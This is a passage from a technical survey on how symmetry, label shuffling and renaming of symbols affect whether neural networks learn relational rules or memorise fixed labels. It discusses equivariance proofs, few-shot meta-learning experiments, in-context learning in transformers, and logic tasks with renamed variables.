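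This argument still holds with random batches, as long as they are chosen without using the tags. Momentum also preserves the symmetry, and *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* extends the result for output labels to AdaGrad and Adam, which adapt the step size of each weight. But the argument fails for a language model that starts from pretrained weights, because the tokens "1" and "2" already have different vectors when fine-tuning begins.

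### What an average over seeds guarantees

Suppose that the training set contains every episode under every tagging equally often, so that renaming leaves it unchanged. The trained weights θ and their rearrangement Pθ then have the same probability distribution. Let f̄(x) be the average of the predicted probabilities over all random seeds, and write E for that average. It follows that

f̄(σx) = E f_θ(σx) = E f_Pθ(σx) = σE f_θ(x) = σf̄(x).

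The average over seeds is therefore equivariant. Unlike the theorem about averaging over renamed inputs, this result doesn't require a convex loss, and it holds even if training stops early.

A single trained network need not be equivariant. Suppose that, when the pictures are blurred, half of all seeds produce a network that gives tag 1 a probability of 0.9, whichever animal has that tag, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.1. Every network is biased toward one tag, but the average probability is 0.5, so a researcher who reports only how often each tag is chosen, averaged over many seeds, would see no bias. Averaging the predictions of a few networks reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The standard deviation of the probability across seeds is 0.4 for a single network and 0.1 for the average of 16 networks.

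Most training sets with random tags are not exactly symmetric, because some pairs of animals by chance have one tagging more often than the other. The guarantee then holds only on average over both seeds and random training sets, so it is even less informative about the single network that somebody uses.

### Labels that never appear in training

An equivariant algorithm cannot distinguish labels that the training set contains no information about. Suppose a classifier has ten possible outputs, but its training set has examples of only six classes. Permuting the four missing labels leaves the training set unchanged, so the algorithm must output each of the four with equal probability across seeds for any given test picture. If one of them is the correct answer, that probability is at most 1/4, so the error is at least 75%. With K missing labels, the error on their examples is at least (K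 − 1)/K.

Real classifiers will usually do worse than this. Cross-entropy training lowers an output unit's score on every example for which that unit is wrong, so a unit that is never right in training seldom gets the highest score. A deterministic equivariant algorithm does worst, because when two or more labels are missing from training, it cannot choose between them and so never outputs any of them.

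*Provable Benefits* proves the bound for addition modulo p. The answer to each problem is the remainder after dividing a sum by p, and all p remainders are equally common. If K remainders are missing from the training set, the expected error over all test problems is at least (K − 1)/p. With p = 97 and 97 random training examples, about 35.5 remainders are missing on average, so the expected error is at least about 36%. For large p, reaching an error of at most ε with high probability takes more than (p − 1)(ln(1/ε) − 1) examples, which is about 2(p − 1) for an error of 5%. A learner that already knew the addition rule and the meaning of each output would need no examples.

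This bound applies to labels that appear only in the output. If a support set introduces new tags, permuting them also changes the test input. Symmetry then requires only that the network treat the new tags alike, which it does if it copies the tag of the matching picture. The bound therefore does not rule out a relational rule that works for new tags, but gradient descent may still fail to find one.

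### Learning that two letters are the same

The simplest relational rule is that two symbols are equal. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) begins with a puzzle in which the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good and the words AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people conclude at once that YY is good and YZ is bad. The paper proves that many training algorithms cannot produce a model that makes this distinction from these examples.

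Let τ be the operation that exchanges Y and Z in the second position of a word and leaves the first position alone. It turns YY into YZ. The training set D contains neither letter, so τ(D) = D. Write L(D, w) for the rating that an algorithm trained on D gives to a word w. If the algorithm is invariant to τ, meaning that L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), then

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The two words, YY and YZ, get the same rating, so at least one rating is wrong. If the network is randomly initialised, the two ratings instead have the same distribution over seeds. They will usually differ in a single run, but YY gets the higher rating only half the time.

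τ is not a relabelling, which would rename Y in both positions and turn YY into ZZ. The theorem applies to algorithms with too much symmetry. They treat Y in the first position and Y in the second as unrelated inputs, so they cannot distinguish a consistent renaming, which preserves the rule, from τ, which breaks it.

A fully connected network has this excess symmetry under one-hot encoding, which represents each letter by 26 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and zeros elsewhere. A two-letter word is then a list of 52 numbers, and the first layer has a separate column of weights for each. The inputs for "Y in second position" and "Z in second position" are zero in every training word, so the data never change their columns. Both columns keep their random starting values, except that weight decay, if used, shrinks them in the same way. Adding layers or more training words without Y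 and Z does not change this.

The encoding determines whether exchanging two letters is an orthogonal transformation, which preserves lengths and angles. The theorem for stochastic gradient descent requires this. One-hot vectors meet the condition, as do any other perpendicular vectors of equal length. The theorem also requires that the transformation leave the distribution of the initial weights unchanged, which is true of independent normal weights with mean zero and equal variance. It still holds if training penalises the squared size of the weights. In a distributed encoding, however, letters share some of their numbers. If Y shares one active position with A and another with G, training on words with A and G changes weights that the network also uses for Y, and the proof no longer applies.

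Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested this with networks of one, two and three hidden layers. Each training set had the 24 doubled words from AA to XX and 48 random words with unequal letters, and each experiment had 40 trials. With one-hot vectors or random perpendicular vectors, the ratings of new words showed no discernible pattern. With a distributed encoding that switched on three of 26 positions for each letter, the networks gave YY and ZZ higher average ratings than YZ and ZY. This was only a partial success. A distributed encoding does not remove the difficulty entirely, because the theorem still applies to two perpendicular vectors of equal length that are also perpendicular to all the training letters, and one can still choose such vectors. Brugiapaglia and colleagues concede that these vectors will probably not stand for any letter.

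The paper also states a version for recurrent networks, which process both letters with the same matrix C, but that version needs a stronger assumption than the paper makes. Consider a network that rates a word by the dot product of Cu and Cv, where u and v are the one-hot vectors of its letters. Training on words without Y and Z leaves the columns of C for those letters at their random starting values. The rating of YZ is the dot product of two independent columns and averages zero over seeds, but the rating of YY is the squared length of one column and is always positive. This network therefore distinguishes YY from YZ even though it meets the stated conditions. The proof shows that exchanging the columns for Y and Z leaves the distribution of C unchanged, but it does not show that one can exchange them for the second letter alone.

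In the paper's experiments, LSTMs (a common kind of recurrent network) also failed with one-hot letters. Given the counterexample, this failure is better treated as an experimental finding about LSTMs than as a consequence of the theorem. Sharing weights between positions can make equality learnable if the network can also compare the results.

### Template tasks and the transformer's advantage

Attention provides such a comparison. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies attention with template tasks, which generate examples by filling placeholders with symbols. One task has the templates "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", with answer +1, and "α = 1; β = −1; print(β)", with answer −1. Different placeholders must receive different variable names. The model is trained on programs with some names and tested on programs with new ones.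 The puzzle about good and bad words is also a template task, with templates αα and αβ.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam do not generalise to new symbols on template tasks, however large the training set. A simplified model shows why. In certain limits, a trained network predicts by combining the training answers according to a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. For a fully connected network, this similarity depends only on the number of positions at which two strings have the same symbol. AA has no matching positions with either BB or BC, so the kernel treats it as equally similar to both, even though only AA and BB are examples of the same template.

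A transformer can also use comparisons within a string. If X is the matrix whose rows are the one-hot vectors of the symbols, then XXᵀ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol and a 0 elsewhere. For example, all four entries are 1 for AA, but only the two diagonal entries are 1 for AB. Renaming the symbols leaves this matrix unchanged, so a function of XXᵀ cannot depend on their names.

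For templates with numerical answers, the paper proves that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer generalises to new symbols. With high probability, its error on a string from any of the templates is at most

C√(ln(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ sets the chance that the bound fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task and model. The quantity ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. It is 1 divided by the probability that the most frequently used symbol appears in an example of a template. If each example draws two names at random from a list of 100, any given name appears in 2% of examples, so ρ = 50. More examples with the same 100 names shrink the first term but not the second. Halving the second term takes 400 names.

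The theorem applies to a very restricted form of training, in which only the final layer of an infinitely wide network learns, while the embeddings and attention weights keep their random initial values. It also assumes that the network uses a cosine activation, that training penalises large weights, and that no string fits two templates. The theorem shows that random attention already supplies enough relational information for the final layer to use. It does not establish whether training all the layers would favour that information over the identity of particular symbols.

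In the paper's experiments, transformers improved on new variable names as the training set grew, but they needed a lot of data for such simple tasks. A small change to the attention weights reduced the amount of data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks. In a standard attention head, the product of two learned matrices, W_K W_Qᵀ, determines how strongly one position attends to another. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replace it with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is one trainable number for each head. The new term adds the dot product of the two symbols' vectors, multiplied by a, to the attention score. This dot product is large when the symbols are the same and near zero when their vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the value a head learns for a from the training symbols also works for new ones.

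Tasks are harder in another way when the answer is itself a symbol. In the copying task, the network must answer A when it sees A and B when it sees B, and is then tested on a new symbol, D. For an attention-only network with the same embeddings at input and output, the paper proves that the test loss on D barely falls at the start of training, even though the training loss does fall, and that this initial decrease in test loss tends to zero as the embedding dimension grows. This happens because early updates change the weights mainly in the directions of the training symbols, and in a high-dimensional space the random vector for D is nearly perpendicular to all of them. The theorem covers only the start of training, but in the experiments copying also got worse as the embedding dimension grew.

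The remedy again uses one number, b, for each head. The product W_V W_Oᵀ determines what a head passes on from the positions it attends to. Replacing it with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI lets the head pass on a symbol's vector unchanged. To handle new tags in the cat-and-dog problem, a network must be able to copy in this way as well as match the pictures.

Together, the two changes add 288 trainable numbers to GPT-2's 117 million. With both, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on the Wikitext2 text collection, but only from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger Wikitext103. These scores measure ordinary language modelling, not whether GPT-2 became less dependent on names. The paper also found that some heads of the pretrained GPT-2 already have unusually strong diagonals, similar to the added identity matrices, so pretraining may supply part of this relational structure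 without any change to the architecture.

### Training from symmetric weights

The argument about seeds assumed that the distribution of initial weights is symmetric. A stronger assumption is that the initial weights themselves are symmetric, so that Pθ = θ for every relabelling. If the data is also symmetric, the equation for one step of gradient descent implies that the weights stay symmetric after every step. Every run then produces an equivariant function, without averaging. Attention matrices that start at zero satisfy this condition, but randomly drawn ones almost never do.

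Symmetry leaves an attention head with few values to learn. With 100 tokens, a table of attention scores between tokens has 10,000 entries. If the table must stay the same under every permutation of the tokens, it has at most two distinct values: one for a token paired with itself and one for two different tokens. Adding a constant to every score does not change the attention weights, so only the difference between these values matters. This difference plays the same role as the number a in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' modified head. If the task includes fixed pairs of tokens, the table must stay the same only under permutations that preserve the pairs, so it has a third value for a token and its partner.

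Musat and colleagues prove a result of this kind for attention-only transformers with several layers and heads. It covers associative recall and a wider class of tasks in which a model must find and combine blocks of tokens from its context. They define a set of elementary operations, such as matching a token to itself, to its fixed partner or to an earlier position, and combine these with the outputs of earlier heads. If the weights start in the space that these operations span, which they call the Invariant Manifold of Inductive Reasoning, gradient descent keeps them there.

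The symmetry argument is exact for the population loss, which averages over the whole data distribution. A finite random training set usually has small asymmetries that can push the weights away from the manifold. Musat and colleagues also make clear that they have not proved that training is drawn to the manifold from outside it, and they support that claim only with experiments. The difference is important, as a toy loss with one weight for each of two tags shows:

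L(u, v) = (uv)² + (u + v − 1)².

This loss stays the same when u and v are swapped. Gradient descent from u = v = 0 keeps the weights equal and ends with both at about 0.45 and a loss of about 0.05. If u starts at 0.01 instead, the gap between the weights grows until u is 1, v is 0 and the loss is zero. If v starts at 0.01 and u at 0, training ends with v at 1 and u at 0. Across random seeds, training would reach each of these two solutions equally often, so the average over runs would be symmetric even though no single run was.

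The manifold also contains more than one solution to a task. A transformer can learn to look up an association in its context or store a fixed pair in its weights, and Musat and colleagues prove that the statistics of the data affect which it does. When several mechanisms for using the context were available, the initial weights determined which one the transformer learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that led to each. Symmetry therefore rules out preferences for particular names but does not determine which of the remaining mechanisms a transformer learns.

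Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can reach relational solutions without an exactly symmetric start. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random sequences in which the last few tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. Each sequence has its own probabilities, so the model must infer them from the context. The paper constructs a two-layer transformer that compares the latest tokens with each earlier stretch of the sequence and gives more weight to stretches that match in more places. Its comparisons use multiples of the identity matrix, so they depend only on whether tokens are equal. If each match adds 2 to the attention score, an earlier pair that matches in both places gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 7.4 for one match and 1 for none.

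D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers, including standard ones. The construction proves only that such a solution exists, but the experiments suggest that training can reach it when memorizing particular tokens helps little on the training data.

### Why cross-entropy can favour a shortcut

The results on symmetric training do not apply when most cats have tag 1. Gradient descent may then fail to find the relational rule, even if that rule is always right and the shortcut sometimes fails. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of failure can occur even in a linear model.

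In Puli and colleagues' example, the answer y is +1 or −1. The input contains a stable feature equal to y, a shortcut feature that agrees with y in 90% of training examples, and 298 noise features. The shortcut feature is ten times as large as the stable one. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with y only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with y and on about 30% of the others. The final training loss was around one billionth, so poor optimisation does not explain the low test accuracy.

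An example's margin is the model's score multiplied by the correct answer, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Cross-entropy continues to fall as margins grow, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the model predicts every training example correctly. For a linear model, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

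This preference for small weights can favour the shortcut over the stable feature. Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. Suppose that there are 1,000 examples and 10,000 noise features, and that the shortcut fails on only one example. A shortcut weight of 0.12 gives the other 999 examples a margin of 1.2 and the exception a margin of −1.2. The model can correct the exception by setting the noise weights to 0.00025 times that example's noise values, multiplied by the sign of its correct answer. This adds about 2.5 to the exception's margin and typically changes the others by only about 0.025. All the margins are then above 1, and the sum of squared weights is about 0.015. This solution uses the shortcut and memorises the exception, even though the stable feature alone would classify every example correctly.

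Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if three conditions hold. Exceptions to the shortcut must make up less than a tenth of a sufficiently large training set, there must be enough noise features for the number of exceptions, and the shortcut feature must be large enough. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, as in their experiment. In Li's two-signal model, a perfect relational signal always received more weight than an imperfect shortcut, but the two signals are equal in size and the model has no noise features for memorising exceptions.

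The stable feature can give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are fewer features than examples, any linear model in their setting with equal positive margins puts zero weight on both the shortcut and the noise. They therefore change the training objective so that increasing a margin beyond a certain size no longer lowers the loss, for instance by adding a penalty on the square of the model's score. In a neural-network version of the experiment, ordinary training gave test accuracy below chance, while the modified losses gave 100%.

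None of these experiments involved renaming labels, but the mechanism carries over to the cat-and-dog problem. The shortcut is "1 for cats", the exceptions are episodes with swapped tags, and the noise is the incidental detail that lets a network memorise those episodes. The fixed assignment may also be easier for a network to represent than a comparison between pictures, which would correspond to the larger size of the shortcut feature. The theorem does not show how large this advantage is in a real network. It also does not apply when the tags are random in each episode, because the exceptions then make up about half of the training set.

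## Experiments with fixed and shuffled class labels in few-shot learning

Few-shot classification has the same format as the cat-and-dog problem, but usually with more classes. In an N-way, K-shot task, the support set contains K labelled examples of each of N classes, and the query belongs to one of those classes. Many experiments use Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Researchers train a model on episodes built from some of the characters and test it on episodes built from the rest. During training, they can keep each character's class number fixed or shuffle the numbers in every episode.

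### Why early work shuffled the numbers

Mureja, Park and Yoo (2017) explain why labels are shuffled in *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network*. They studied networks that write to and read from an external memory, using an experimental design similar to that of Santoro and colleagues (2016). The network receives one image of a character at a time, together with the correct label for the previous image, so it must classify each image before it sees the answer. If a character always had the same label, the network could slowly learn the pairing in its weights. Shuffling prevents this, so the network has to store each pairing in its external memory during the episode.

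When a character first appears in an episode, the memory contains no number for it, so accuracy should be low. In five-way tests on new characters, an existing memory network was right 21.6% of the time on first appearances and 66.7% on second appearances. Mureja and colleagues' modified network scored 31.1% and 85.6%. First guesses can beat the 20% expected by chance because a new character never shares a number with another character in the episode. A network that always ruled out the numbers already taken and guessed among the rest would average (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1)/5, or 45.7%, on first appearances.

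### Fixed numbers and the unused support set

Yin and colleagues tested what happens without shuffling. One method they studied, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), learns starting weights. For each new task, it takes a few steps of gradient descent on the support set and then classifies the queries with the adjusted weights. Yin and colleagues gave each of 1,200 training characters a permanent number from 1 to 20, with 60 characters per number, and every task contained one character for each number.

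With one example per class, MAML classified only 7.8% of the queries correctly in tasks with new characters, where guessing would give 5%. It had learned to rely on its starting weights, which classified 99.2% of queries in the training tasks correctly before any adaptation, so the support set could add at most 0.8 percentage points. These weights encoded a class label for every training character but none for the new ones. MAML still adjusts its weights to the support set of a new task, but Yin and colleagues argue that a memorising network is a poor starting point for learning from so few examples.

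Their remedy penalises the information in the weights that MAML does not adapt to each task. It treats each of these weights as a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance, and adds a term to the training loss:

average loss + β · KL(q(θ)‖N(0, I)).

Here q(θ) is the learned distribution of the penalised weights, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A table that assigns one of 20 numbers to each of 1,200 characters contains 1,200 × log₂20, or about 5,200 bits, so storing it in these weights incurs a large penalty. A general procedure for using the support set can be much simpler. With the penalty, accuracy before adaptation on the training tasks fell to 5.0%, exactly chance, and accuracy on new characters rose to 83.3%.

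Yin and colleagues also tried limiting the information that passes from the query to the output, but this was less reliable. They suggest that the network can work out its answer first and send only the answer through the bottleneck, which would take just 4.3 bits per query in the 20-way task. They saw this kind of failure when the task was to report how far an object had turned. There, networks that memorised the training objects also had lower training error than those that used the support set, so the training loss favoured memorisation.

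Some models fail with fixed class labels even though they use the support set. On Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, MAML with five examples per class had a training accuracy of 21.0% before adaptation, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It therefore had to use the support set during training, but scored only 41.6% on new classes, compared with 53.8% for the regularised version.

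### What shuffling adds

Yin and colleagues show their results for the 20-way Omniglot task with shuffled labels only in a graph, where adding a small penalty to MAML slightly improves its performance. Rajendran and colleagues give a direct numerical comparison on other tasks and explain shuffling as one case of a more general method they call meta-augmentation.

Meta-augmentation keeps each picture but changes its label, using the same random change ε for the support set and the query. The picture alone no longer determines the answer, so the model has to work out ε from the support set. This makes the tasks mutually exclusive, since no fixed assignment of labels to pictures can solve them all. Ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating a picture of a cat, does not prevent memorisation because the picture still determines the label.

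Rajendran and colleagues measure the effect by the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the picture X is known. If Y′ is the changed label, and the picture and its new label together determine which change was made, then

H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε).

In the cat-and-dog problem with fixed labels, H(Y|X) is zero. Swapping the labels on a coin toss raises it to one bit, which must come from the support set. With five classes, shifting every label cyclically by the same random amount adds log₂5, or 2.3 bits. Choosing among all 120 permutations involves 6.9 bits of randomness, but one picture's label can carry only 2.3 of them. The formula does not apply in that case because several permutations give the picture the same new label.

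Rajendran and colleagues trained models under three conditions to separate the effect of shuffling labels from that of more varied tasks. The first condition divided the classes into fixed groups and gave each class a fixed label. The second kept the same groups but shuffled the labels within them, and the third also drew new groups at random. Every task had one example per class. Tasks had two classes in D'Claw, a small robotics dataset, and five in the other datasets.

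| Dataset and method | Fixed groups, fixed numbers | Fixed groups, shuffled numbers | Random groups, shuffled numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, Prototypical Networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, Matching Networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

On Mini-ImageNet, 12.5 of the 15.8 percentage points that MAML gained came from shuffling the class labels alone. Prototypical and Matching Networks classify a query by comparing it with the labelled examples, so their answers don't depend on which label each class gets, and shuffling labels within fixed groups of classes made no difference to them. They still improved when the groups varied, which shows that a fixed set of tasks hurts even a model that cannot learn an identity shortcut.

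The Omniglot result is very different from the 7.8% that Yin and colleagues found with fixed numbers. Rajendran and colleagues used five classes per task instead of 20 and stopped training early. They conclude that a model can avoid memorisation if it has enough training data, but early stopping may also have helped. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) found that MAML's accuracy on validation tasks with fixed numbers first rose and then fell as it memorised the training tasks. In their 20-way Omniglot test, MAML averaged 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points.

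The random seed can also affect how training fails. Rajendran and colleagues trained two models on Mini-ImageNet with fixed class labels, changing only the seed. One model largely ignored the support set. The other used it on the training tasks, but in a way that did not work for new classes, a problem they call learner overfitting.

Pan and colleagues also compared fixed and shuffled numbers in a memory-augmented network. With fixed numbers, the network scored 23% on five-way tasks and 11% on ten-way tasks, barely above chance. With shuffled numbers, it scored 45% and 32%. Adding a penalty that pushed the network's summaries of different support sets apart raised the fixed-number scores to 59% and 26%. However, Pan and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using test accuracy, so these two scores are probably too high.

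### Regression

A regression task has no class numbers to shuffle, but if it has several outputs, a researcher can permute those in the same way. For a single output, Rajendran and colleagues add the same random amount to every answer in an episode. When the task is to report how far an object has turned, this sets a new standard position in each episode, and the network has to work out that position from the support set.

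This change reduced MAML's mean squared error on new objects from 3.74 to 2.34. Drawing the shift from a continuous range left the model unable to fit the training data well, so Rajendran and colleagues used four fixed values instead. The method also depends on the support set revealing the shift, so a separate random shift for each answer would only add noise.

### Memory in the weights or in the context

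These experiments compared class labels that never changed with labels that changed in every episode. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied a range of conditions in between. They gave transformers eight labelled Omniglot images followed by a query. In most of their experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could store the labels in its weights (in-weights learning) or find them among the eight examples (in-context learning).

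The researchers tested in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. To test in-context learning, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two new characters, so that only the examples could reveal the answer. To test in-weights learning, they used training characters with their original labels but left the query's character out of the examples.

The main variable was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the examples. In other sequences, the characters were random, so the query's character was usually absent. Raising the share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Raising the number of training characters had a similar effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from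 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters.

Training loss alone does not explain this preference for the context. A model that has memorised all the labels can answer every query, but with 1,600 characters and 90% of sequences bursty, a model that only copies from the examples has no answer to copy in almost 10% of sequences. However, memorising all the labels takes a long time because each character is rare, while a copying rule learned from some characters also works for others.

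Chan and colleagues also gave each character several possible labels, which amounts to partial shuffling. For each sequence, they chose one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout. In-context learning grew stronger with the number of labels per character. If a character has m equally likely labels, a memorised label is right only 1/m of the time, while copying the label from the examples is right whenever the character appears among them.

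Varying how each character was drawn had a similar effect. Models trained on 20 drawings of each character learned more in context than models trained on only one. The variation made both kinds of learning harder, especially in-weights learning.

A transformer could both memorise characters and use the context when some characters were much more common than others. The best balance came from a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1, in which the second most common character appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With 1,600 characters, the ten most common would account for about 37% of all appearances. The transformers memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones, but did not memorise the rare ones. Chan and colleagues measured this after 400,000 to 500,000 training steps, and the balance might differ after longer training.

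Their results show gradual trends rather than a sharp threshold. Later work has focused on induction heads, circuits in a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 model by Reddy that represents an induction head with three parameters. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) varied how often the query's class appeared in the context. When it appeared many times, training tended to skip an early phase in which the network memorised pairs in its weights.

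*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives approximate thresholds for how bursty text must be for language models to form induction heads. It splits burstiness into frequency, which is how often the first token of an earlier pair recurs, and reliability, which is how often the same second token then follows. Induction heads were weak or absent when the context was only 32 tokens long. From this, the paper speculates that they require a frequency between 0.1 and 0.2 and a reliability between 0.1 and 0.15. These values come from ordinary text, so they may not apply to few-shot classification.

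### How the preference reverses with longer training

Chan and colleagues noticed that some models moved from in-context to in-weights learning as training continued. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies this change in a two-layer transformer trained on 12,800 characters with fixed labels. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and a query that showed one of them again, usually in a different drawing. The model could therefore always answer correctly, either by copying the label from the sequence or by memorising which label belonged to each character.

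To find out which strategy the model relied on more, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context, as in the cat-and-dog problem. Copying scores 100% on this test, and using the labels from training scores 0%. The transformer mostly copied at first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the two strategies coexisted, and the model relied increasingly on the memorised labels. Its score eventually fell to zero.

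The final strategy still used the context, but only to narrow down the possible labels. When the correct label was absent from the context, the model performed barely above chance. When the correct label was present but attached to one of two unrelated characters, the model chose it 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. During training, the model had learned which label belonged to each character, but it could use this only to choose between the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. Chan and colleagues' test for in-weights learning would miss this identity shortcut because the test leaves the query's character and its label out of the context.

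The two strategies shared part of a circuit. For copying, first-layer heads attached information about each character to the label that followed it, and second-layer heads then found the label attached to the query's character and copied it to the output. Later in training, the first-layer heads attended to their own positions instead, so the second layer selected a label by its memorised association with the query. To check this, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at earlier points in training with its final version. After the circuit had formed, this changed the model's behaviour very little. Freezing the first layer stopped the shift between strategies.

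They also found that in-context learning lasted if the context contained the same drawing as the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that varied drawings encourage in-context learning, because variation across the training set makes a character harder to memorise and an identical drawing in the context makes it easier to match to the query.

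The same reversal occurs in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer that never develops induction heads, so the circuit that Singh and colleagues found cannot be the only cause. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes how a model that can solve a task from either its context or its weights first uses the context and then gradually switches to the weights. In that paper's main experiments, however, each context had its own rule for assigning labels, and training involved about 410 million of these rules, far too many for the model to memorise.

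### Random label vectors in TAIL

*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) extends shuffling to the vectors that represent the labels inside a network. Its model, TAIL, is a transformer with a dictionary of 100 learned label vectors. In each episode, TAIL randomly assigns each class a different vector from the dictionary. The transformer receives the labelled examples and the query, scores the vectors in use, and translates the highest-scoring one back into a class label. For five classes there are about 9 billion possible assignments, compared with 120 ways of shuffling five numbers.

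Woerner and colleagues prove that this makes TAIL equivariant in distribution. If S is the support set, x the query and σ a permutation of the labels, then

g(σS, x) has the same distribution as σg(S, x),

where g is TAIL's prediction and σ renames only the labels in S. Suppose that, in the cat-and-dog problem, TAIL assigns vector 17 to tag 1 and vector 42 to tag 2. If the user swaps the tags, the opposite assignment is just as likely. It gives the transformer exactly the same vectors as before, so the transformer chooses the same vector, which now corresponds to the other tag.

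As with averages over seeds, a single prediction can still change when the labels do. The theorem also holds for any weights, even if the network ignores the support set. A network that always chose vector 17 over vector 42 would choose each tag half the time and satisfy the theorem, but its accuracy would be no better than chance. The random assignment makes such a rule useless during training, so training pushes the network to learn from the examples.

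Random selection also trains vectors that a small task would otherwise never use. In a five-class episode, each of the 100 vectors has a 5% chance of being selected. After 200 such episodes, the chance that a given vector is still unused is about 0.004%. Woerner and colleagues could therefore train TAIL on tasks with at most five classes and test it on tasks with up to 100.

With one example per class, TAIL was the most accurate method tested until the number of classes reached 70, when two simpler methods overtook it. One trains a linear classifier on the support set, and the other compares the query with the average example of each class. A version of TAIL trained on up to 50 classes stayed ahead of both throughout. All the methods used features from large pretrained networks, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet results.

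Woerner and colleagues did not test TAIL with fixed label vectors, so it is unknown how much random assignment contributes to its accuracy on five-class tasks. TAIL does need some way of varying the vectors to handle 100 classes, because if training only ever used five, the other 95 would remain untrained. Gradually adding vectors to the dictionary made training faster, but the assignment was random with or without this change. Other design choices had large effects. For instance, when each item could attend only to earlier items in the sequence, average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images fell from 87.6% to 70.6% with five examples per class.

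## Experiments with interchangeable symbols in logic and graphs

Logical formulas allow the same comparison between fixed and varied names as few-shot episodes, with the advantage that a program can check whether an answer satisfies the formula. A model therefore gets credit for any correct answer, not only the one in the dataset. Işık and Li used such formulas to test what happens when the training data contain a regularity only in the variables' names.

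### Formulas with a fixed order of names

Işık and Li trained transformers on two tasks. In propositional logic, the model reads a formula such as "d and not c" and writes values that make it true, here d = 1 and c = 0. In temporal logic, it writes a trace that satisfies the formula. Each task had 800,000 training formulas with up to five variables.

They then renamed the variables in each training formula and its answer so that variables first appear in every answer in the same order. If this order is alphabetical, the formula "d and not c", with the answer "d = 1, c = 0", becomes "a and not b", with the answer "a = 1, b = 0". The logic is the same, and a model can still learn the task by working out which variables the formula constrains. But the rule "write a first, then b" now also holds for every training answer. If a model applies this rule to a test formula that still reads "d and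 not c", it gives values to a and b instead of d and c. Renaming the test formulas in the same way would not solve this, because it requires the answer that the model has yet to find.

The table shows the results on a common test set, with alpha-covariance for formulas with five variables. The last four rows come from a separate experiment with the original names but only 80,000 training formulas.

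| Training data and model | Propositional: correct | Propositional: alpha-covariance | Temporal: correct | Temporal: alpha-covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, standard transformer | 95.62% | 76.02% | 98.23% | 91.80% |
| Renamed, standard transformer | 41.57% | 10.65% | 34.13% | 40.91% |
| Renamed, random renaming | 93.85% | 93.23% | 97.96% | 98.86% |
| Renamed, random embeddings | 93.25% | 92.98% | 95.94% | 98.29% |
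| Renamed, symbol-invariant transformer | 98.03% | 100% | 98.24% | 100% |
| One tenth, standard transformer | 63.26% | 53.31% | 87.47% | 85.64% |
| One tenth, random renaming | 57.48% | 95.06% | 89.50% | 97.82% |
| One tenth, random embeddings | 55.23% | 90.18% | 87.32% | 94.34% |
| One tenth, symbol-invariant transformer | 70.43% | 100% | 93.46% | 100% |

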